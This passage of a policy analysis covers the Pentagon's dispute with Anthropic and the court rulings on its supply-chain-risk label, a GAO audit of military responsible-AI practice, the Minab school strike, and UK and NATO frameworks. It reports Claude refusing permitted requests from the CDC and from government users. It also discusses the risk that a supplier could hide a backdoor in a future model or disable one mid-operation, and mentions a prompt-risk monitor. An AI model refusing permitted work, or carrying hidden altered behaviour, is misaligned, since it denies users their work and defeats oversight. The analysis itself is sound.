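The Pentagon held that it would obey the law and needed no further permission from a company. Michael also thought that Anthropic wanted a role in operations. According to him, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. His distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

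### From an ultimatum to a designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and told him to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Lin pointed out that these threats are inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

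Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and that week the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

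The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Yet on 4 March he wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a deployed model to alter it or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence. It then changed its argument, saying its real concern was that Anthropic could quietly alter the behaviour of a future version before delivering it.

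The revised argument is technically sound, because tests may not reveal a backdoor. But the problem applies to every supplier, and Judge Lin wrote that the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth's strategy makes the problem worse, because replacing models more often makes the Pentagon more dependent on what suppliers put into each new version and leaves it less time to test that version.

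### Why did two courts disagree?

The Pentagon used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The Pentagon's national security systems | Procurement across the federal government |
| The threat it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | On the majority's reading, "any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
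| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Three judges upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider orders in March. In August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied the statute. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. The ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, and Judge Lin stressed that the department may choose any supplier.

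The D.C. Circuit was more favourable to the government from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court supervision of military technology during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

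Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. The most detailed account is *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep old versions forever. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

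In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the statute, which include "sabotage". She read it as requiring deception, which an openly stated contract term does not involve. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a threat.

The two rulings conflict on free speech but not on the statutes, which use different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower definition. On free speech, the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Judge Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its public statements.

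There is evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the term, which suggests that accepting it would have prevented the designation. But Michael wrote that the risk had increased because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a company's interviews are weak evidence of whether its software is safe. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, and anger at the publicity better explains why it tried to cut the company off from every military contractor.

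On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and objected that the Pentagon justified skipping advance notice with a single sentence about urgency. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request.

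The petition was still pending on 20 November, when the legal site Lawfare published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, but the general ban on doing business with Anthropic has no effect.

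### What did other companies accept?

The Pentagon made "all lawful uses" a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Google, OpenAI and xAI have models there, so they presumably accepted the same or similar terms. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, for which the two sides had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He runs Anthropic, which had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his description is weak evidence of how well the layer works. But it does suggest that a company can accept every lawful use in its contract and still put technical safeguards around its model.

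This is possible because a supplier can limit a model's use in several ways, and an "any lawful use" clause clearly removes only the first:

- **A contract term** forbids a use, as Anthropic's policy did. The supplier depends on the customer to obey it and may never learn of a breach.
- **Training** makes the model refuse certain requests. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to correct this.
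- **A filter or monitor** around the model can block requests or report them. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.
- **Refusal to supply** the next version leaves the customer with an ageing model.

A refusal trained into a model can be worse for a commander than a contract term, because a lawyer can read the contract before an operation, while the refusal may appear only when an officer makes an unusual request under pressure. If the Pentagon wants models that perform every lawful task, it needs to test for unwanted refusals as well as include a clause in the contract. It also has to decide which refusals to keep, because a model that obeys any order from anybody on the network is easier for an intruder to misuse.

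In his strategy, Hegseth ordered programme managers to require modular designs, in which another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. This would reduce every supplier's power without any argument over terms, because a department that can switch models in a week is much less constrained by any one company's policy.

### Should a supplier set limits at all?

The case for the government starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary and cut the budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over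 lawful operations". The court's majority similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

A supplier's veto can also be a security problem. A model that stops during an operation has failed, whether an enemy or a conscientious developer stopped it. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, argued that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Using several suppliers with different policies would worsen the problem, since officers might have to remember which model they can use for which task.

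The opposing argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is old. Judges and legislators wrote surveillance law when a government could collect far more records than its analysts could read. Language models can read those records, which removes that practical limit without any change in the law. The executive branch also makes the initial decision about what is lawful, often in secret, and can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

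Developers also know more about a model's weaknesses than buyers do, because they have seen it fail in thousands of tests and can judge where it is likely to fail again. A developer that rules out a use because the model is not ready for it is following both secure by design and the Pentagon's own principle of reliability. Henderson's distinction also applies here, because a limit that the customer has read and signed cannot surprise anyone in the middle of an operation.

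Anthropic's technical expertise supports its limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on mass surveillance. The company is well placed to judge whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. AI engineers have no special authority on whether the state should be able to watch its citizens on a large scale, which is mainly a political question, although the risk that a model collects more than its user intended is partly technical. A limit based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough, so Anthropic's case would be stronger if its contract named the test Claude would have to pass before it could be used in autonomous weapons.

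The government has the better argument about who should have the final say, because a company should not be able to overrule a lawful order during a war. But this does not justify the designation, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do. Congress could also write either limit into law. That would bind the secretary and every supplier, and it would have the democratic authority that a usage policy lacks.

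A practical compromise could follow the authority to operate, in which a named official accepts the risk. The Pentagon could require each supplier to list the uses for which its model is not ready, and let a senior official override an item by signing for it. The government would still make the final decision, and investigators would know which official made it and what the supplier had warned about.

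Such a system depends on suppliers being candid, and the dispute gives them reasons to hold back. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members fear being treated the same way, without any findings or process. A company that thinks its model is unsafe for a certain mission now has to consider whether it could lose every Pentagon contract by saying so in writing. When the Defense Innovation Unit tried out its worksheets in 2022, it wanted to spare companies that kind of fear.

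## Do military AI projects follow the frameworks?

Many military AI projects follow the frameworks in part, but outsiders cannot tell how many follow them well. The best evidence is an audit that GAO published on 14 October 2026, after senators asked it to review how the Pentagon carries out and oversees responsible AI. The auditors asked ten project teams about their own practice and also examined the offices meant to help them. Most of the teams had begun to follow the frameworks, but the offices had more serious problems.

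### What ten projects reported

The auditors surveyed ten of the department's components and asked each about one use case, a specific situation in which it uses AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction, Special Operations Command, and Cyber Command. The use cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports most of the components' answers.

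| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Project requirements that match the responsible-AI tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies set up in guidance, or begun | Nine |
| Steps towards oversight activities in guidance | Seven |

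The six projects in the first row that had identified operational risks were following CDAO's risk guide, since every system used in a war has such risks. The four that had identified none are more worrying. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. That is only a partial excuse, because teams are supposed to assess risks early, while they can still change the design cheaply.

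The answers about requirements matter because suppliers build what the requirements describe, and testers check whether they have done so. If the hypothetical drone team never turns "governable" into a required rate for recognising unfamiliar scenery, nobody will test for it. However, a project can meet a tenet without mentioning it. An engineer who demands a 95 percent detection rate has written a reliability requirement, even if nobody has connected it with a memorandum from 2021. Some of the four projects may therefore have had better requirements than their answers suggest.

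Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs once it was in service. The Defense Innovation Unit found in 2022 that military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. If a project leaves monitoring undecided until fielding, its contract may give it no access to the logs and its budget may have no money for analysts.

These numbers cannot be extended to the whole department, as the auditors cautioned. CDAO officials knew of 378 AI use cases in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. That count cannot include most of the 100,000 agents that users had built on GenAI.mil by April. Even if the ten projects had been a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent. An outside researcher could not easily draw a better sample, because the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies,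 does not have to publish an inventory of its AI.

The officials were describing their own projects, which usually makes answers more favourable. They answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, months before Secretary Hegseth issued his AI strategy and opened GenAI.mil to the whole department. The auditors updated their summaries of the ten cases through March 2026, but the survey answers describe practice under the older, slower regime. Nobody has published a comparable survey of projects working to the 30-day target for new models.

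### Three people and a council that stopped meeting

CDAO's Responsible AI Division supports the rest of the department with tools and advice. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions for it, including one for an AI ethicist. According to CDAO officials, three were filled in February 2026, and the office was unlikely to fill the others while it reorganised under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

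Three people are too few even for an advisory role. If they each spent a full year of about 220 working days on nothing else, they could give each of the 378 known use cases less than two days. The division does not need to inspect every project, because the components carry out the work themselves. But officials told the auditors that more access to people who know the guidance would help them apply it, and the division is the obvious place to find them.

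The Responsible AI Working Council, the permanent working-level group on the subject since May 2021, was also supposed to help components learn from one another and discuss how to apply CDAO's guidance. CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including a government-wide effort on AI risk and writing more guidance, such as the GenAI Toolkit. The auditors conducted almost all of their survey during this gap, which may have affected some of the answers.

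The gap had practical effects. Officials from four components told the auditors they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and that the Air Force struggled to obtain other components' practices while building its own oversight system. The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter setting out who does what or how often the council must meet, so the auditors warned that it could lapse again.

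If each component has to invent its own oversight, the department will adopt AI more slowly. The Air Force wanted to copy what other components had already worked out, which would have saved time. Hegseth would probably still see a charter for a council as the kind of process he wants less of. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, he called it "unacceptable" that the department runs on staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years. He has a point, because meetings that lead to no action don't help soldiers.

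### Tools that projects cannot use and models they cannot inspect

Fully staffing the division would not remove every obstacle. In its survey response, the Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Many of the most dangerous military uses of AI, including much of targeting and intelligence, depend on classified networks. A team could read CDAO's questions on an unclassified computer, but it could not record answers there that described a classified sensor or target. To test a classified model, it would have to do without the software that the toolkit recommends or get each tool approved and transferred separately. The guidance is therefore easiest to follow for unclassified office software, where mistakes usually do the least harm.

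The Air Force reported a different problem, which was that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The brigade faces the same difficulty with its hypothetical vendor, but the Air Force has far more buying power. If most projects have to record the origin of a model's training data as unknown, reviewers will soon treat "unknown" as a normal answer.

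Contracts could help with both problems by requiring documentation and letting government testers run a model on a classified network. The Pathway assigned CDAO and other offices to write an Acquisition Toolkit with standard contract clauses for testing, monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was still under development in September 2025, more than three years later, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how federal agencies buy AI.

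### How much of the Pathway is finished?

CDAO's records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort (about 45 percent) as incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after Deputy Secretary Hicks signed it.

*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on the small blog Bureaucracy Times, compares this figure with targets that it attributes to the department's management plan for fiscal 2025. The targets were 56 percent by the end of fiscal 2024, 76 percent a year later and 84 percent by the end of fiscal 2026. If these figures are right, in April 2026 the Pentagon had not quite reached the level planned for September 2024 and was about 14 lines of effort short of the target for September 2025.

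The percentage is a poor measure of responsible AI, though. Appointing a responsible-AI lead and building a toolkit each count as one line of effort, even though the toolkit takes far more work. According to Bureaucracy Times, the auditors also found that CDAO had not developed any metrics for responsible AI itself. CDAO could therefore complete all 64 lines without knowing whether the average system had become more reliable.

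Some of the unfinished lines may also have lost their purpose since 2022, because the department has reorganised CDAO and changed its strategy. Dropping them could be sensible, but the Pentagon should do so openly, so that components know which tasks they still have to do.

### Earlier audits and what became of them

Auditors had already warned about unclear responsibilities, including in the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024). The evaluators examined only strategy and policy, and left acquisition for a possible later study. They found that CDAO's charter, due by 1 June 2022, was still a draft two years later, as was a companion instruction on AI policy. CDAO staff said that the charter needed agreement from across the department and that the office responsible for publishing policies was short-staffed.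 Officials at CDAO and in the chief information officer's organisation said the missing policy had caused confusion about CDAO's role.

CDAO issued its charter in November 2024. Nine months later the office moved down a level, and the charter needed rewriting. In August 2026 Pentagon officials told GAO that they were still coordinating the update and a second document defining what each component must do when components collaborate on AI. They expected to finish by April 2027, almost five years after the first deadline.

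The Pentagon also could not fully identify the people in its AI workforce or the positions that require AI skills, GAO reported in December 2023. The department planned to mark the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out GAO's recommendation in full. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. The shortage in CDAO's ten-post division is known because someone counted the posts, but a similar shortage in a brigade or an engineering command might not appear in any record.

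GAO's review of 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including four Pentagon acquisitions, shows the problems that arise when teams have to learn alone. The Pentagon first funded one of the 13, the Maven imagery project, without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries because the contracts did not define clearly enough what the vendors owed. They have since written more precise requirements and added performance measures for the next contracts. They also began giving several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to a larger purchase.

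Another team could save months by starting with Maven's later contracts, but no Pentagon policy requires anyone to record such lessons. The same review gives a civilian example. Officials at the federal disaster agency FEMA expected a damage-detection model to become less accurate on pictures from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor about problems with the model's accuracy but did not document this feedback, so colleagues who use the same contract elsewhere may have to rediscover the weaknesses.

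| Review | Main recommendations to the Pentagon | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, March 2022 | Seven, on AI strategy, inventory and collaboration | Six closed; guidance on roles and responsibilities still open in August 2026 |
| GAO, June 2023 | Department-wide guidance on buying AI | Partially addressed |
| GAO, December 2023 | Assign responsibility and set a timeline for defining the AI workforce; make personnel plans consistent | Two open, one partially addressed |
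| DoD Inspector General, November 2024 | Publish an implementation plan for the 2023 AI strategy; approve the charter and the companion instruction | The first closed; the second open at publication |
| GAO, April 2026 | Collect and share lessons from AI purchases | Open |
| GAO, October 2026 | Give the working council a charter; address the division's staffing needs | Both open in late October 2026 |

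The Pentagon usually agrees with its auditors. It accepted both October recommendations in an email, although CDAO officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts. By 22 October, eight days after publication, it had carried out neither and did not answer NPR's question about when it would. The lack of action means little so soon, and the older recommendations are better evidence. The six from 2022 that the auditors have closed mostly required somebody to publish a strategy, a plan or a list of definitions, while those still open tend to require offices to settle who is in charge or to find people and money.

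Neither watchdog can compel the Pentagon to act, so the auditors suggested that Congress consider ordering it to carry out the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. Explaining why the guidance itself has so little force, Czyz told NPR that the 2021 memo on the tenets is "not a department instruction".

### Do projects that use the toolkits get better results?

No published study appears to compare projects that used the toolkits with projects that did not. The auditors asked whether projects had oversight, requirements and monitoring, but did not measure whether those projects' systems made fewer mistakes or resisted more attacks. The quality of a project's paperwork may not match the quality of its system.

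Comparing projects that used a toolkit with projects that didn't would be misleading, because the toolkits are voluntary. Careful teams are more likely to use one, and they would probably have built better systems than other teams even without it. The comparison could also make a toolkit look worse than it is if commanders insist on it mainly for their most dangerous projects, which would fail more often for reasons unrelated to the toolkit's questions.

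The small number of projects is another obstacle. Suppose 20 percent of projects suffer a serious failure without the toolkit and 10 percent with it. Researchers would need about 200 projects in each group, or 400 in total, to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference, and the department could count only 378 use cases. Researchers would do better to compare more common outcomes, such as the share of planted attacks that succeed or the number of faults found after fielding.

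CDAO could start such a comparison with little extra work. The January 2026 strategy already requires it to measure how AI systems affect missions, so it could record which projects used a toolkit and at what stage. It could also introduce the toolkit in some randomly chosen units several months before the others and compare their results in the meantime. Until somebody does this, the case for the toolkits rests on the quality of their questions and on what happened in particular failures.

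### The school in Minab

The worst reported failure came during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, now supplied by the software company Palantir, helped the forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

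The deaths are better established than their cause. American officials cited in press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation by 26 November, so the public could not check those accounts against the evidence. Officials who talk to reporters about a failure may also have reasons to emphasise the role of either the software or the people who used it.

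Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. President Trump had ordered Claude phased out over six months only the day before the war began. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His uncertainty is plausible because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model.

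Both companies' statements and the press accounts could all be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still show an old record to an officer, who then bases the final decision on it. Whether this counts as a fault in the software depends partly on whether the software showed how old the record was, which is not publicly known.

Several parts of CDAO's guidance are relevant to the reported causes. It is unclear whether anyone applied this guidance to Maven, which is older than both the toolkits and the ethical principles.

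CDAO asks teams to examine their data and warns that risk changes over time. Much of its advice concerns the data used to build a model, whereas the reported problem at Minab was the information fed to a finished system. A technical check for unfamiliar images would probably not have caught the problem, because an old image of a legitimate target looks normal. A project team could have asked how old a target record may become before somebody must check it again. The answer would have protected the school only if it had become a firm rule, such as requiring the software to withhold any target whose record is older than a set number of days until an analyst has looked at a recent image.

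**Human involvement.** CDAO's risk guide covers how people work with the machine, including the danger that they stop checking for themselves. Careful review is possible even when forces strike 1,000 targets a day, or about one every 86 seconds. If checking a target took 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 333 hours of work, which 14 people on duty at all times could do in a day. Three shifts would require 42 people, a small number compared with the forces involved in such a campaign. It is harder to give reviewers up-to-date information from a source other than the system they are checking. If they only reopen the same stale record, their approval does not verify the target.

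**Warnings.** The toolkit asks a team to set up a way to report concerns and incidents. If people did raise concerns before the strike, as the press accounts suggest, they had some way to report them, but nobody was required to act on them. A worksheet can name the officer who receives a warning, but it can't make that officer stop a strike, especially when commanders are pressing for speed.

CDAO wants teams to monitor deployed systems for falling performance. For a targeting system, the clearest sign of an error is the result of a strike, which comes too late for the people killed. Monitoring could still have helped beforehand if somebody had tracked the age of the records on the target list or regularly compared a sample of targets with fresh imagery. If 10 of 1,000 targets had become civilian buildings, a random check of 100 would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one.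 Finding one might persuade a commander to recheck the whole list, but a clean sample could easily make a commander too confident in it.

Answering the toolkit's questions would not by itself have stopped the strike, because a team can answer badly and proceed. The law of war already requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, but the toolkit could have prompted engineers to build that duty into the system months earlier, by showing the age of every record and holding back old ones. The investigators' findings, if the Pentagon releases them, should show whether Maven had any such safeguard and whether somebody overrode it.

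## How do other militaries govern the AI they deploy?

The Pentagon set out its responsible-AI tenets in a memo, whereas the British Ministry of Defence has issued a formal directive, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), dated November 2024. It specifies what staff "must" do with AI and which officials are responsible for it. NATO, Australia and Canada work from similar principles. China has published general positions, but outsiders can see almost nothing of what it does in practice.

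### British principles and JSP 936

British policy starts from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which set out five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Four resemble the Pentagon's, but human-centricity has no close American equivalent. It requires teams to assess how a system affects people, including the targets of military action, throughout the system's life.

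The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turns the principles into duties. It applies to all ministry staff, from the first idea for a system to its disposal, and covers target recognition, planning aids and language models for personnel work. It exempts search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of common office assistants, though someone has to judge which uses are low-risk.

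In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice, so it is more binding than the Pentagon's voluntary RAI Toolkit. A team that cannot meet a requirement may still "tailor" it, provided the team justifies the change in writing and assesses and manages the extra risk. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its cover note that the publication is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. JSP 936 is also an internal order, which the ministry can rewrite without asking Parliament.

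The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does its job, so designers could make almost any concept acceptable by keeping people in meaningful control. But it sets two limits that the American toolkits lack. Teams must not adopt AI where they cannot gather enough assurance for the level of risk, and they must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

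### Who answers for a British system?

Each organisation within the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organisations had done so, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report based on the officers' own statements. These organisations range from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, which makes nautical charts. Every year each organisation sends a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. When a system moves from developers to a fighting force, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk.

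The ministry calls these officers' role "strategic and facilitative", and they do not test or certify anything. The Army's officer is accountable for whether the Army has a working process, while project leaders manage most of the risks. For each agreed use, a project must state who is ultimately accountable and where people exercise control. If the use changes, such as when an army moves a vehicle classifier trained in the desert to a city, the team must examine both again.

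The level of ethical risk determines who approves a system:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore reach a minister if it is dangerous enough. The central ministry sets these levels for everyone, whereas under the Pentagon's risk guide the decision maker sets the limits.

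The rating's weakness is that it measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team thinks its drone algorithm would pose a severe risk without a detector for unfamiliar scenery, and a moderate risk with one. The decision then stays within the Army. If the detector later proves unreliable, the system was riskier than its rating, and nobody in the central ministry had to approve it. Testing the safeguard independently before the team settles the rating would reduce this problem. The ministry's detailed framework for rating risks is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not public, so outsiders cannot see where "moderate" ends and "major" begins.

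### Evidence and security

The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a learned model, so it relies on testing. A team must define the conditions in which the system will operate and set performance targets for them. It must also show that the system behaves safely outside those conditions. The Pentagon's principle of reliability, by contrast, limits testing to a system's defined uses.

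Teams must keep three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to decide when to stop training. A different team uses the third to verify the result, which makes it harder for developers to tune the model to the test data. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new, since retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well.

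When AI replaces a person, a team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. The ministry's example is a program that plans vehicle routes. This is a sensible starting point, but a comparison of average error rates would miss that a program may repeat one mistake in every unit that uses it, whereas human planners' mistakes vary.

The same directive also covers security. The ministry requires Secure by Design for all its information systems, including AI. Teams must analyse threats to the development environment, suppliers and data, including data poisoning and misleading inputs. They must tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability they could not remove. Reducing the number of ways an attacker can get in is recommended ("should") rather than required. The ministry also warns that building a secure system may no longer be enough, and that systems may have to monitor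 and defend themselves.

Teams must assure and document the origin of all training and test data, including data from third parties. This requirement is probably too strict for the current market, because hardly any buyer of a large commercial language model can meet it. The ministry must either forgo most of those models or routinely tailor the requirement for the systems whose data is hardest to trace.

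### How well does the British system work?

The ministry's report describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Every senior officer's statement identified a need for more qualified people, which the ministry calls its most significant challenge. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms. Without them, each organisation negotiates separately with the same suppliers. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

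The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. Readers cannot check this because it does not give the number of systems, their breakdown by risk rating or the number of projects stopped. GAO's survey of American projects was small but found specific gaps. The reports may differ more because of who wrote them than because of how the two militaries behave.

Few outside assessments of JSP 936 exist. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who found eight areas where the directive is difficult to apply, including managing evidence and human-machine interaction. They examined the directive's requirements, so their findings show where projects are likely to struggle but not how many do. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that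 Britain still buys AI through a process designed for physical equipment. A model that tested well can fail six months into service as adversaries adapt, yet JSP 936 only requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". A later handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre gives developers more practical guidance, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

AI use in ordinary staff work gets less attention. The UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to a freedom of information request reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). JSP 936 requires documents produced with AI to be labelled as such, but its exemption for low-risk office tools may cover much of this writing.

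In June 2026 the ministry's leaders also began to press for speed. Their open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), calls for a shift away from "scepticism and occasional use" and announces a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. Much of this resembles Hegseth's strategy, but the letter gives nobody the power to waive requirements. It promises a new legal and ethical framework, and work with the UK AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

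In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) urge the government to invest in mandatory testing and to be more open about how it implements its policies. JSP 936 already makes testing mandatory on paper, so openness is the more useful of the two demands. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether teams run the tests or tailor the requirements to avoid them.

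The ministry does allow some outside scrutiny. Its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes critics, had met ten times by October 2025 and reviewed draft policy and real cases, but it only advises. Committees of both houses of Parliament have examined military AI. The National Audit Office could survey projects as GAO did, but it does not appear to have done so.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
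|---|---|---|
| Do the rules bind? | The responsible-AI toolkits are voluntary; separate rules on authorisation, testing and autonomous weapons bind | JSP 936 binds ministry staff, who may tailor requirements they cannot meet |
| Who is accountable? | An authorising official accepts the security risk; the toolkit recommends one accountable senior person per project | A senior officer in each organisation, and an approver whose rank depends on the risk |
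| How does security come in? | Mainly through the authority to operate | Through compulsory threat analysis and Secure by Design in the same directive |
| Who checks from outside the programme? | GAO, the inspector general and the operational test office | An advisory panel and parliamentary committees; independent ethics assurance is good practice for large projects |

### NATO, Australia and Canada

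In October 2021 NATO's members approved six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The last five correspond closely to the Pentagon's principles. NATO added lawfulness, which makes sense for an alliance whose members have signed different treaties. The principles are a shared commitment, but each member writes and enforces its own rules, and NATO does not inspect compliance.

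NATO (2023) announced that its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board had begun work on a certification standard, due by the end of that year, to help projects apply the principles. In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development. Members could avoid repeating one another's checks if they all trusted the certificate, but they would first have to agree on how much evidence it should require.

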